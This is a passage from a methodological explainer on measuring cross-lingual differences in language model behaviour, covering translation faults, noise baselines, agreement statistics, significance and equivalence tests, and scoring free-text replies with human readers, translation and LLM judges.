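Two items can both be 1.14 logits harder in Telugu for different reasons. One might be a maths problem in which the translator left out the word "each", so the correct calculation no longer gives the answer in the key. The other might be a faithful translation of a question about American contract law, a subject on which the models' training data contains very little Telugu text. The DIF analysis gives the same result for both, although the first is a fault in the test and the second is a gap in the models' knowledge.

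Scoring errors can look the same. The program that read the French "2.000" as two would have mis-scored only problems with answers of a thousand or more, so those items would have seemed harder in French.

Dhar and colleagues attribute the shifts to translation and suggest retranslating or removing the affected items. Retranslation would help with the maths problem but not with the question on contract law, and removing the legal question would hide a real weakness in the models. They also propose that translation causes more shifts in the languages least related to English. Their figures for Global MMLU fit this poorly, since Chinese and Japanese are unrelated to English but had about as many shifted items as German. Swahili stands out with more shifted items than any of these, and the models have probably seen far less text in it, so uneven knowledge seems to explain at least part of the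 difference.

In practice, then, DIF gives bilingual reviewers a list of items to read. If they find a translation mistake, they can correct it and run the item again. If the shift disappears, the mistake probably caused it. If the translation was sound, or the shift remains after the correction, the item should stay in the test, because it may be measuring something that Telugu speakers will encounter.

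### Personality questionnaires

When a translation changes what an item measures, the change is harder to notice in a personality questionnaire than in a maths problem, because the questionnaire has no correct answers for reviewers to check.

In a 2026 study in *Royal Society Open Science*, researchers in China gave five chatbots (ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Ernie 3.5 and Le Chat) the Big Five Inventory-2, a 60-statement questionnaire that measures openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability. Each chatbot completed it 30 times in English and 30 times in Chinese, and Le Chat, which comes from a French company, also did so in French. According to PCWPlus' *Más nyelven más személyiségük van az AI chatbotoknak*, a Hungarian news report on the study, ChatGPT-4o scored 4.74 out of 5 for openness in English and 4.03 in Chinese, while DeepSeek-V3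 scored 4.38 in English and 4.81 in Chinese.

Concluding that ChatGPT is less open in Chinese requires evidence that the two versions of the questionnaire are invariant for chatbots. PCWPlus mentions no such test, and five chatbots would be too few for the usual one, which estimates each item's loading from how answers vary between respondents. Repeating the questionnaire 30 times shows how steady a chatbot's answers are, but it doesn't increase the number of respondents.

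Psychologists don't assume invariance even when the respondents are people. When they adapt the Big Five Inventory-2 to a new language, they validate it in a separate study, such as *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2*. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review covering an older 44-item version, reports metric invariance across 31 countries for every trait except neuroticism. Some items, typically those on openness, also worked less well in South and Southeast Asia and in Africa.

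*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* found that language models have an "agree bias", a tendency to agree with statements in a pattern that would be highly unusual in humans. This can distort scores because questionnaires usually include reversed items, where agreeing lowers the score. A chatbot that agrees both that it is curious and that it has little interest in ideas gets a score near the middle of the scale. If ChatGPT-4o agreed more readily in Chinese, its openness score would fall towards 3 even if nothing resembling openness had changed.

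The doubts also apply to comparisons within a single language. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 models questionnaires and behavioural tasks on personality and attitudes to risk, and compared the results with those from large human samples. They concluded that the models' apparent profiles come mostly from how they were measured.

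The Chinese wording can't simply have made the statements about openness easier to agree with, because then both chatbots' scores should have moved in the same direction. Instead, ChatGPT scored 0.36 points higher than DeepSeek in English and 0.78 points lower in Chinese. The change of language evidently affects the two models' answers differently. To find out whether this has anything to do with how they behave, a researcher could ask both chatbots in both languages for, say, unusual product ideas for the herbal shop, and check whether the number and originality of the ideas follow the questionnaire scores.

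The researchers warn that the scores do not show a real personality. They also advise against using chatbots in place of people in social surveys, because the chatbots' answers did not closely match those of human samples from the countries where the chatbots were developed.

### Questions chosen because the languages diverge

A researcher may also search for questions that a model answers well in English but badly in another language. MBZUAI's *New method reveals major cross-lingual gaps in language models* (2025) describes an automated search for such questions by researchers at MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi, and other institutions. They had GPT-4o translate existing English questions. A program then made small changes meant to preserve each question's meaning but make it harder in the target language. At each step, the program kept the most promising versions and changed them further.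 The search produced about 6,000 pairs of questions in English and 16 other languages.

Ten models answered nearly all of these questions correctly in English, but their accuracy fell by more than 50% on average in the other languages. Even in Chinese, which has a huge amount of training data, the average drop was almost 60%. These questions are valuable to a developer who wants to fix a model, and each costs only about five cents to find.

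But they do not show that the models are half as good in Chinese. Suppose a model can answer 10,000 ordinary questions in English but fails on 300 of them in Chinese. A perfect search would find those 300, and the model would score 100% on them in English and 0% in Chinese. A much worse model that failed on 3,000 would get the same two scores on the questions found for it. The size of the drop depends on how the researchers selected the questions as well as how good the model is, so nobody can use it to calculate the overall failure rate, which is 3% for the first model and 30% for the second.

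The amount of computation the search needed may better indicate how common such faults are. MBZUAI reports that finding questions that confused the models took more computation in French, German and Spanish, which suggests that these faults are rarer in those languages. This is only a rough indication, since the search may also work less well in some languages. The program also altered the questions to make them difficult, so they may not resemble anything a real user would type.

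Deleting questions can create the opposite bias. A developer who removes every question that gets different results in Swahili will get a test on which the model seems to behave much the same in Swahili as in English, whether or not it serves Swahili speakers well. To estimate how common a fault is, a researcher has to draw questions at random from the kind of requests she cares about, before seeing any answers, and remove a question only if a reviewer finds a mistake in it.

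The questions from a search can still serve as a separate set for checking whether a repair has worked. But some of the failures may disappear without any repair, because a search for wrong answers in Chinese also finds questions that the model got wrong only by chance.

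## Separating the effect of language from ordinary noise

Suppose the founder asks a model in English whether to put the family savings into his herbal remedy shop, and the answer is yes. He pastes the same question into a new conversation, and the answer is no. If he had written the second question in Hindi, he would probably have blamed the language for the difference.

### Why a model contradicts itself in one language

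A model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Chat services usually pick the next token at random in proportion to these probabilities. This is called sampling, and an early choice of "yes" or "but" can change everything that follows. According to *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for analysing test results, sampling can make one model's results differ between two runs by more than the reported gap between two different models.

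The form of the question also adds noise. A model may change its answer to a multiple-choice question when the researcher reorders the options, labels them with numbers instead of letters, or slightly rewords the question.

Researchers can reduce the noise from sampling by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks unlikely tokens. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token. But its answers may then be consistent and less accurate. When Piratla and colleagues asked Gemini when Kreeda Bharti was founded (the right answer is 1992), its answers averaged 1991.7 at the default temperature, give or take 8.4 years. At zero, it always gave 1986. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of model tests, advises against changing the temperature to reduce noise and recommends collecting several answers to each question instead.

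Those repeated answers also provide the noise baseline. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses such a baseline to study how retraining changes a model. Before comparing the old version with the new one, it compares two sets of answers from the same unchanged model, which should not differ on average. For languages, this means comparing two sets of English answers before comparing English with Hindi.

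Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, ran such a control on the written reasoning of six models in seven languages. They took cases where a model had reached the right answer in both languages and scored how well the steps in its two explanations matched, from 0 to 1. The averages were only 0.50 to 0.63. To see how much of the mismatch came from language, they reworded the questions in English and compared two English explanations. In every combination they tested, the two English explanations matched better than an English explanation and one in another language. Language did make a difference, but a score of 0.6 doesn't mean that it caused the whole 0.4 gap from a perfect match, because two English explanations don't match perfectly either.

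### A worked example

Say that a model answers yes to the savings question with probability 0.9 in English and 0.7 in Hindi. Two English runs agree if both say yes or both say no:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

The same calculation for two Hindi runs gives 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. For one run in each language it gives 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66.

An English run and a Hindi run therefore disagree 34% of the time, but most of this disagreement would occur without any change of language. Two runs in the same language agree (82% + 58%) / 2 = 70% of the time on average, so the baseline disagreement is 30%. The remaining 4 points are due to the difference between the languages.

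Those 4 points are the square of the difference between the two probabilities. If p is the probability of a yes in English and q the probability in Hindi, then

½[p² + (1 − p)² + q² + (1 − q)²] − [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] = (p − q)²

and (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04. Squaring makes moderate differences look tiny. Out of 100 people who ask in Hindi, 20 fewer will get a yes than out of 100 who ask in English, and nobody would guess this from "4 points of excess disagreement". It is best to report both numbers.

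The baseline has to come from both languages. Someone who measured noise only in English would compare the 66% agreement between languages with the English baseline of 82% and attribute 16 points to language, four times the actual effect. Someone who used only the Hindi baseline of 58% would see no effect of language, because English and Hindi answers match more often than repeated Hindi answers do. This mistake is easy to make because noise varies with the language. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) finds significantly more variation between runs in lower-resource languages.

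Extra noise in Hindi is also a difference between languages, and Hindi speakers will notice it because they get less dependable advice. Subtracting the baseline separates this problem from a shift in the model's usual answer, but doesn't make the noise harmless.

Comparing only the most common answer would miss the difference, since that answer is yes in both languages. If the probabilities of yes were 0.6 and 0.4, the gap would still be 20 points and the excess disagreement still 4 points, but the most common answer would change from yes to no.

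In a real test, the researcher doesn't know the probabilities and must estimate them from repeated runs. With 20 runs per language, the standard error of the gap (roughly, how far the estimate typically differs from the true value) is 12 points, so a measured gap of 20 points could easily be luck. With 100 runs per language, the standard error falls to 5.5 points.

### European values questions in eight languages

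Labat and colleagues used trivial changes to each question as their baseline. They took 24 professionally translated statements from the European Values Study, each with five possible answers that mostly ran from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". They varied the order of the answers (120 possible orders), the labels (letters or numbers) and the ending of the prompt (nothing, a space or a new line). This made 720 versions of each question per language, or 5,760 across the eight languages. They recorded the label to which the model gave the highest probability, so there was no sampling and all the variation came from the prompt.

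They gave ten of the questions to more than thirty open models and the other 14 only to the seven most consistent. One of their measures is plurality agreement, which is simply the share of the most common answer. If pᵢ is the share of answer i,

PPA = maxᵢ pᵢ

Their other measure, Shannon entropy, takes all the answers into account:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is 0 bits if the model always gives the same answer, 0.47 bits for a 90–10 split between two answers and 1 bit for an even split. Labat and colleagues also calculated both measures after merging the answers into agree, neutral and disagree, because "agree" and "strongly agree" hardly conflict. With three categories, the highest possible entropy is 1.58 bits.

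Even the best models were only moderately consistent. For Llama-3.1-70B, the most common of the five answers made up 59% of the total on average, or 77% after merging. The corresponding figures for Qwen2.5-72B were 59% and 73%. Llama-3.1-8B was the least consistent of the seven, at 40% with five answers, compared with about 20% for picking at random.

These figures don't show whether the disagreement has anything to do with language. A model with a plurality of 60% might waver in every language, or it might hold firm but different opinions in German and Czech. To separate the two cases, the researchers calculated mutual information, which is how much the entropy of the response R falls once the language L is known:

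I(R; L) = H(R) − H(R | L)

The last term is the entropy within each language, averaged across languages. In the savings example, the pooled answers are 80% yes and have an entropy of 0.722 bits. The average within a language is 0.675 bits, so knowing the language reduces the entropy by 0.047 bits.

Four of the statements show how Llama-3.1-70B's answers varied, after merging:

| Subject of the statement | Total entropy (bits) | Part explained by language (bits) |
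|---|---:|---:|
| Needing a job to develop one's talents | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| Shame in receiving social benefits | 1.27 | 0.12 |
| Putting work before leisure | 1.56 | 0.51 |
| Taxes to prevent pollution | 0.11 | 0.08 |

The model's answers varied more on social benefits than on jobs, but nearly all the variation on benefits also occurred within single languages. On jobs, language explained more than half of the variation, and the most common answer was "agree" in seven languages and "disagree" in one. On whether work should come before leisure, Llama mostly agreed in two languages, was neutral in three and disagreed in three.

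Averaged over the seven models, language mattered most for these two statements about work and for two about family duties: caring for one's parents and having children. It mattered least for the statement that employers should favour men over women, which every model mostly disagreed with in every language. Labat and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning for harmlessness may have made the answers uniform on subjects such as discrimination but not on others. So neither the polyglot nor the multitude hypothesis fits all of a model's answers.

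The order of the answers mattered about as much as the language. For four of the seven models, mutual information was higher for order than for language. Labat and colleagues then adjusted for the number of possible values, since there are 120 orders but only eight languages, and found that language mattered more for all seven. By either measure, a test with one fixed order would be risky, because a stronger preference for the first option in Czech than in German would look like a difference of opinion.

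The study did not test how much answers change when the statements themselves are reworded. The most probable label can also differ from the answer a model would give if it wrote one out. The study tested only open models with at most 72 billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to today's leading models.

### What accuracy and raw agreement conceal

When questions have right answers, the simplest statistic is the accuracy gap, which is the percentage correct in one language minus the percentage correct in the other. A model can score the same in both languages while making different mistakes, so researchers also count how often its answers in the two languages agree.

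A model usually becomes more consistent across languages as it becomes more accurate, because each question has only one right answer. If a model gets 90% of questions right in each of two languages, and its mistakes in one are unrelated to its mistakes in the other, it will give the right answer in both 81% of the time. At 50% accuracy, this falls to 25%.

*Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) proposes a test for whether a method does more than this. The test compares consistency separately for questions the model got right in both languages, in one, or in neither. Two right answers should always match, and a right answer should never match a wrong one, so most of the evidence comes from questions the model got wrong in both languages.

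Agreement also falls as the number of languages grows. If a model is 90% accurate in each language and its mistakes are unrelated across languages, it has a 66% chance of answering a question correctly in all of four languages, but only a 12% chance in all of 20. A headline such as "consistent on only 12% of questions" may therefore mostly reflect the number of languages tested.

### Agreement beyond chance

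Chance-corrected agreement subtracts the matches that would occur by luck. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version called κp for comparing different models on multiple-choice questions. It works equally well for comparing one model's answers in two languages.

First comes the observed agreement. For each question, multiply the probabilities that the model gives to an option in the two languages, add up the products over all the options, and then average over the questions:

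c_obs = average of Σₒ p₁(o) · p₂(o)

Next comes the agreement expected by chance. Let a₁ and a₂ be the average probabilities of the correct option in the two languages, and let k be the number of options. If the mistakes are unrelated and spread evenly over the wrong options, then

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

κp = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

A value of 0 means the two sets of answers agree only as much as unrelated sets with the same accuracy would, and a negative value means they agree less. If the probabilities are unavailable, a researcher can give the chosen option a probability of 1 and the others 0.

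For example, a model might give the same answer to four-option questions in English and Hindi 70% of the time. If it is right 90% of the time in English and 70% in Hindi, chance agreement is 0.63 + 0.03/3 = 0.64, and κp is 0.06/0.36, or about 0.17. If it is right only half the time in each language, chance agreement is 0.33 and κp is 0.55. Raw agreement is the same in both cases, but the less accurate model repeats far more of its mistakes across languages, so a high κp does not show that a model performs well.

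*What if I ask in alia lingua?* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) applied κp to eight small open models in 20 languages of Global MMLU. κp was higher for larger and more accurate models. It was also higher for science and mathematics questions than for humanities questions, which fits the idea that answers vary more where culture matters. Translation could also contribute, since differential item functioning lowers agreement.

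Every model also agreed more with itself across languages than with other models in the same language. This comparison is useful, but a noise baseline would require the same model's answers to reworded questions in one language. Such a baseline matters for κp in particular because the formula uses probabilities. An unsure model that gives its options probabilities of 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05 has an observed agreement with itself of only 0.46, even if nothing changes.

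The formula also needs a correct option, so it can't be used for the European values questions. A researcher could instead use Cohen's κ, an older statistic that estimates chance agreement from how often each answer occurs in each language, but it doesn't account for accuracy. Mishra and colleagues give an example with six questions, in which two sets of answers are each right five times and agree five times. Cohen's κ for this example is 0.71. They report a κp of 0.45, but they leave out the chance of matching on a wrong option, and including it gives 0.43.

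### How evenly a model serves its languages

With 20 languages there are 190 pairs to compare, so researchers often want one number for the whole set. A common choice is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the scores divided by their mean. A model that scores 90, 80 and 70 in three languages has a coefficient of 0.10. One that scores 42, 40 and 38 has a coefficient of 0.04, so it looks more even, although the first model is better in every language.

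Hu, Vulić and Korhonen (2025), in *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models*, analysed published results for 13 models and variants on 11 tests. They found that the older models mBERT and mT5-Base performed worse than GPT-4 but more evenly across languages.

Plain averages are also misleading when languages appear in different tests. Haitian Creole appeared in only one test, which was fairly easy, so its average score put it among the ten best-served languages. Hu and colleagues therefore divide each score by an estimate of what a typical model would get on that test in that language, and calculate the coefficient from these ratios. They also rank languages after adjusting for test difficulty, which moves Haitian Creole down to 34th. But dividing by a typical score hides weaknesses that all models share, because if every model is poor in Burmese, a poor score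 in Burmese counts as normal.

Noise also adds to the spread in scores across languages. A model with a true accuracy of 80% in every language will typically score within about 2.5 points of that on a 250-question test, so its scores will rarely be identical.

### Why likelihoods mislead across languages

Some researchers skip questions altogether and measure how well a model predicts ordinary text in each language. The usual statistic is perplexity. For a text of n tokens it is

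PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ ln P(tᵢ | earlier tokens))

and a lower value is supposed to mean a better model. Dividing by n causes trouble when languages split into tokens differently. Suppose a model finds an English sentence and its Russian translation equally predictable and gives each a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰, which corresponds to 60 bits. If the English has 20 tokens, that is 3 bits per token and a perplexity of 8. If the Russian has 40 tokens, it is 1.5 bits per token and a perplexity of 2.8. The model seems to be much better at Russian only because its tokenizer, the program that splits up the text, cuts Russian words into smaller pieces.

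*Apples to Apples?* (2026) shows that this happens with real models. BLOOM, an open multilingual model, was trained on little Russian text, yet Russian had the best perplexity of the four languages compared. Dividing by the number of characters or bytes (the units in which computers store text) distorts the results in other ways. Chinese uses few characters per sentence, so it came last on both measures, even though it had the second-largest share of BLOOM's training text of the four.

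To isolate the problem, the researchers tested 50 small models on texts with the same content. Each model was trained on one of ten languages with one of five vocabulary sizes. Rankings by perplexity, bits per character and bits per byte correlated strongly with the number of tokens, characters or bytes (absolute correlations of 0.81 to 0.94). The researchers recommend adding up the bits for whole sentences that mean the same in each language, without dividing by length. This total did not correlate significantly with any of these counts. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) also calls it arguably the fairer comparison.

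Comparing the likelihoods a model assigns to text in different languages still requires good translations and enough of them. In a comparison of English and German, rankings were unstable with up to 100 sentences and settled at around 500. Some languages may also be inherently harder to predict. A model that predicts Hindi text well may still give worse advice in Hindi, so measuring likelihoods can't replace testing its behaviour.

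### Swiss popular votes in four languages

Swiss voters receive an official booklet before each federal vote, in German, French, Italian or Romansh. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave nine leading models summaries from these booklets and asked them to vote yes or no on 48 proposals from 2021 to 2026. He left Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro out of the main comparison because it refused 98% of the German questions. "Same vote" in the table means that all of a model's answers to a proposal agreed, and the other columns show how often it voted yes.

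| Model | German | French | Italian | Romansh | Same vote |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% | 97.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% | 93.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 45% | 52% | 51% | 46% | 83.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54% | 60% | 56% | 58% | 81.2% |
| Command A | 50% | 50% | 40% | 54% | 77.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% | 58.3% |
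| Mistral Large | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% | 50.0% |

DeepSeek's 81.2% consistency is more impressive than Grok's similar score because Grok votes no on almost everything. If each model had voted at random at the rates in the table, Grok would still have given the same vote in all four languages about 61% of the time, and DeepSeek only about 14%.

Barmettler asked each question once per language at temperature zero, so the study has no proper noise baseline. He also varied how much of the booklet the models saw, from the summary to the full text with arguments on both sides. Votes stayed the same across the three versions 81% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. This is a rough substitute for a noise baseline, since the longer versions contain new information. Several models changed their votes between languages about as often as some did between versions of the booklet. Llama and Mistral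 changed theirs between languages much more often than that.

### When the answer is missing

Mistral voted yes on 17% of the proposals in German and 82% in Romansh. Barmettler counted 42% of its Romansh responses as refusals and left them out, so the 82% is based on about 28 responses. The figure would be about 48% if every refusal counted as a no, and about 90% if every refusal counted as a yes. Mistral was therefore more willing to vote yes in Romansh than in German however the refusals are counted, but the difference could be anywhere from about 31 to 73 percentage points.

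Leaving out refusals could skew the results if they aren't random, since a model may refuse precisely the proposals it would have voted against. Some responses may also have been wrongly counted as refusals. Barmettler's program looked for the words for yes and no in each language, and counted ambiguous or multi-paragraph responses as refusals. A model that handles Romansh poorly may only have failed to answer in one word.

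Refusals can also make a model look more consistent than it is. If it votes yes in German, French and Italian but refuses in Romansh, the table counts its vote as the same in every language, even though a Romansh speaker gets no answer.

In an extreme case, refusals can remove a whole language from the comparison. A forum post called *Do frontier LLMs still express different values in different languages?* describes a test in which four models rated topics such as religion, abortion and free speech from 0 to 100, with 20 answers for each topic in each of four languages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave almost everything 60 to 70, except in Hindi, where it refused all 20 times. Its ratings had a low average spread across languages, 4.2 points compared with 6.9 for Claude Opus 4.6. But a refusal has no rating, so the spread leaves out Hindi, where Sonnet behaved most differently.

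A report should give the share of missing answers for each language next to the other results, along with the highest and lowest figures that the missing answers could have produced. Comparing only questions that the model answered in both languages is cleaner, but those questions may be less controversial than the ones left out.

### Testing whether a difference could be chance

Even without missing answers, a gap between two languages may be due to chance. Since the questions are the same in both languages, the best tests are paired, meaning they compare the answers question by question. This removes the noise from some questions being easier than others.

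For yes-or-no answers, researchers use McNemar's test. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and says yes to 75 in English and 65 in Hindi. If these were two unrelated sets of questions, a gap of 10 points or more would occur by chance about 12% of the time. But the model gave the same answer in both languages to 80 of the questions. Of the other 20, it said yes only in English to 15 and yes only in Hindi to 5. If neither language made a yes more likely, these 20 should split roughly evenly, like coin tosses, and a split at least this lopsided would have a probability of about 4%. This probability is called the p-value, and researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is below 5%.

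McNemar's test detects a shift in one direction, so it can miss inconsistency. If the 20 changed answers had split 10–10, the test would not have been significant, even though the model changed its answer to a fifth of the questions. In the Swiss study, Command A contradicted itself on 23% of the proposals, but none of its McNemar tests was significant.

For other measures of agreement, a permutation test is often simpler. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) tested what models know about mythology by asking questions in several wordings in two languages. Results correlated more strongly between wordings in the same language than between wordings in different languages. To check whether chance could explain this gap, the researchers shuffled the labels of the ten wordings 5,000 times and recalculated the gap each time. Shuffling rarely produced a gap as large as the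 real one, with p-values of 0.005 or less for every model.

Repeated answers to the same question are no substitute for answers to new questions. Labat and colleagues collected 138,240 answers from each of their seven main models, but to only 24 questions, which gives little evidence of how often answers to other value questions would differ between languages. Kaplan words each question in six ways and therefore resamples whole questions. His program repeatedly draws questions at random from the list, allowing repeats and keeping all six wordings together, and recalculates the result each time. The spread of these results shows how much the result depends on the choice of questions. *evalci* reports that standard errors that account for such grouping can be more than three times as large as those that ignore it.

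Testing many pairs of languages creates false alarms. Barmettler compared six pairs for each of eight models, for a total of 48 tests. With a 5% threshold, two or three would probably be significant even if language had no effect. He used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 × 1/48, the second with 0.05 × 2/48 and so on. The largest p-value that falls below its own threshold counts as significant, as do all those ranked before it. On average, no more than about 5% of the results counted as significant should then be false alarms. Seven comparisons remained significant after the correction, three for Llama (all involving Italian) and four for Mistral.

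### Showing that two languages do not differ

Language may still affect the other six models, because a non-significant result can mean either that there is no difference or that the test was too small to find it. Barmettler also checked whether models' German and French votes differed on the same proposals that divide German- and French-speaking Switzerland. He found no significant relationship, but estimated that with 48 votes he had only about a 55% chance of detecting a moderate one.

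To claim that a model's behavior does not differ meaningfully between two languages, a researcher needs an equivalence test. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) and *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explain the standard method, two one-sided tests. The researcher first chooses a margin, the smallest difference that would matter. One test checks whether the data rule out a true difference above the margin, and the other checks whether they rule out one below minus the margin. If both are ruled out at the 5% level, the languages count as equivalent. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval, a range of values compatible with the data, lies entirely between minus the margin and the margin.

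Suppose the margin is 5 points and a model scores 1 point lower in Hindi than in English:

| Questions | Standard error (points) | 90% interval for the gap (points) | Conclusion |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 250 | 2.5 | −3.1 to 5.1 | Undecided |
| 1,000 | 1.25 | −1.1 to 3.1 | Equivalent |
| 20,000 | 0.28 | 0.5 to 1.5 | Equivalent, though significantly different |

In the last row, the difference is real but too small to matter by the researcher's own standard.

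The result of an equivalence test depends on the margin, which statistics can't supply. A gap of 5 points might be tolerable for trivia but not for drug doses. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of 5 points to test whether eight models with similar results were equivalent, because the gap between them and another group was 30 to 48 points. It also reported the results for margins of 3 and 7 points. The researcher should choose the margin before seeing the data, because afterwards it is always possible to find one wide enough to make the results count as equivalent. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), which calculated its margins afterwards, says that they only rule out larger effects and do not establish equivalence.

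A model could say yes to 70% of the questions in both languages and still answer many of them differently from one language to the other, so a developer who wants to claim consistency should set a margin for excess disagreement as well as for the difference in averages.

Equivalence testing also gives developers less to gain from a small test. If a developer asks only 50 questions in Swahili, an ordinary significance test will probably find no difference, and the developer can report that none was found. With an equivalence test, 50 questions will almost never be enough to support a claim of equivalence. Swahili will usually need more questions than French, because answers tend to be noisier in low-resource languages.

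## Scoring free-text answers and agent actions in many languages

Agreement statistics and equivalence tests need answers that can be counted, such as yes or no. But when a founder asks a model about using his savings for a herbal remedy shop, he gets several paragraphs of advice. Before comparing replies in Hindi and Russian, a researcher has to give each one a score or a label, such as "praises the plan" or "warns against using the savings".

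There are three common ways to score replies in many languages. Native speakers can read the replies in each language. A second language model, called an LLM judge, can score them in the original language. A translation system can also put them all into one language, usually English, so that one person or program can score them. Each method can make replies in two languages, such as Hindi and Russian, seem to differ when they don't, or can hide a real difference.

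### Human readers

A native speaker of Hindi can usually tell real praise from ordinary politeness. But different people usually score the Hindi and Russian replies, and if the Russian readers are stricter about what counts as praise, the Russian replies will look colder. Bilingual readers can check for this by scoring a sample of replies in both languages. The analysts in the ISD's election study rechecked only the responses whose English and Spanish scores differed most. This could expose scoring mistakes that had created a difference, but not mistakes that had hidden one.

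Another option is to have one person read the responses in every language. In April 2026 Camelia Baluta, who had tested language skills for 12 years at a US government language school, tried this for *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models*. She sent 12 requests to Claude Sonnet 4.6 three times in each of six languages (English, French, Romanian, Spanish, Italian and German), which produced 216 responses. A program measured their length, formatting and overlap with the English text. Baluta then read the responses to five of the requests closely, using the scale the US government uses to grade people's language skills.

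By reading the answers, Baluta could explain results that the program could not. Romanian descriptions of a rainy afternoon in a city overlapped least with the English ones, and she found that they were on topic but written in a Romanian literary style, with umbrellas blooming on the pavements like mushrooms after rain. The Romanian advice on honouring a dead relative read well but mentioned none of the Orthodox customs a Romanian would expect. In response to a request about emotional support, only the German replies gave the number of a crisis line.

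French responses averaged 266 words and German ones 205, and Baluta suggests that French speakers may be getting more information. Word counts are weak evidence for this, because many compounds that take several words in French are a single word in German. Counting the separate pieces of advice would be a better test.

The study's only assessor also translated the requests and wrote down what she expected to find, and she necessarily knew which language she was reading. She reports in the results that the Spanish replies to an ambiguous question go straight to advice, but writes in the discussion that they ask for more context. A second assessor might have caught this contradiction. With 12 requests, one model and six well-resourced European languages, the study can suggest what to look for, such as missing local customs, but can't show how common it is.

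### Translating before scoring

Many programs for checking facts or detecting empathy work well only in English. *Found in Translation* (Gupta, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) therefore translated 12 models' replies from 30 languages into English and compared each one with the same model's English reply.

To compare information, they asked 150 factual questions. A language model split each reply into separate claims and checked whether the other reply supported them. Suppose the Hindi reply makes 10 claims, and the English reply supports 8 of them. That is a precision of 0.8. If the English reply makes 20 claims and the Hindi one supports only 8, recall is 0.4. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two:

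2 × 0.8 × 0.4 / (0.8 + 0.4) = 0.53

Without recall, a short and vague Hindi reply could get a perfect score.

The empathy comparison used 100 Reddit posts from people seeking support. Three classifiers checked whether a reply expressed feelings such as warmth, whether it showed an understanding of the person's situation, and whether it asked about the person's feelings. Two replies counted as consistent only if all three results matched.

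GPT-4o was the most consistent model on both measures, with average scores of 0.68 for information and 0.82 for empathy. Llama 3.1 8B was the least consistent, at 0.32 and 0.45. Aya Expanse 8B, a model built for multilingual use, scored 0.61 for information in Romance languages but only 0.06 in Dravidian languages such as Tamil. These models are now old, but the method can be used on any model.

To see how much the translation system contributed, Gupta and colleagues translated English replies into ten other languages and back. The back-translated replies scored 0.86 to 0.94 against the originals, so translation loses some information, but much less than the gaps they found. Native speakers of the ten languages rated how well the translations preserved information, giving an average of 4.26 out of 5. However, the test compares each reply with its own back-translation, so it leaves out the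 ordinary variation between two separate English replies.

They did no such check for empathy because they would have needed multilingual readers with clinical training. Translation seems most likely to mislead when scoring empathy. Hindi has respectful and familiar words for "you", but both become "you" in English, so a respectful reply and an overfamiliar one can look the same. A translator can also create a difference by making a routine courtesy look like a heartfelt compliment.

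*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro, 2026) compares ways of instructing four LLM judges in 27 languages. For machine translations involving African languages, it also compares the judges' scores with human quality ratings. The rank correlation was 0.24 to 0.33 when the judges first translated the text into English, and 0.33 to 0.41 when they scored the original text using English instructions. This test put translating first at a disadvantage, because clumsy wording counts against a translation but can disappear when a model puts it into English. Translating first is still reasonable for checking facts, but scoring the original is safer for judging tone.

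### Do LLM judges give the same verdict in every language?

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five judges on five tasks, including maths questions, translation and summaries, in a total of 25 languages. The judges scored correct reference answers with the same content in every language, so their verdicts should not have varied by language. Fu and Liu treated each language as a rater and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. They report an average of about 0.3, but their results for the individual judges and tasks average 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5.

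Kappa is misleading here because it makes the verdicts look less consistent than they were. Since every answer was correct, a good judge would say "correct" almost every time, and chance agreement would be very high. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers on a reading test and had a kappa of only 0.14. These two figures imply that its verdicts in any two languages matched about 96% of the time, compared with 95.5% expected by chance. GPT-4o had the highest kappa in the study, 0.54 on summaries, but its verdicts there matched only 79% of the time. Mehrabi and colleagues saw kappa collapse in the same way when they scored reference answers, and they call it an artefact.

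Some of the judges were still poor. Llama 3.3, for example, accepted only 54% of the reference translations. The test also contained no wrong answers, so it could not detect a judge that was too lenient in some languages.

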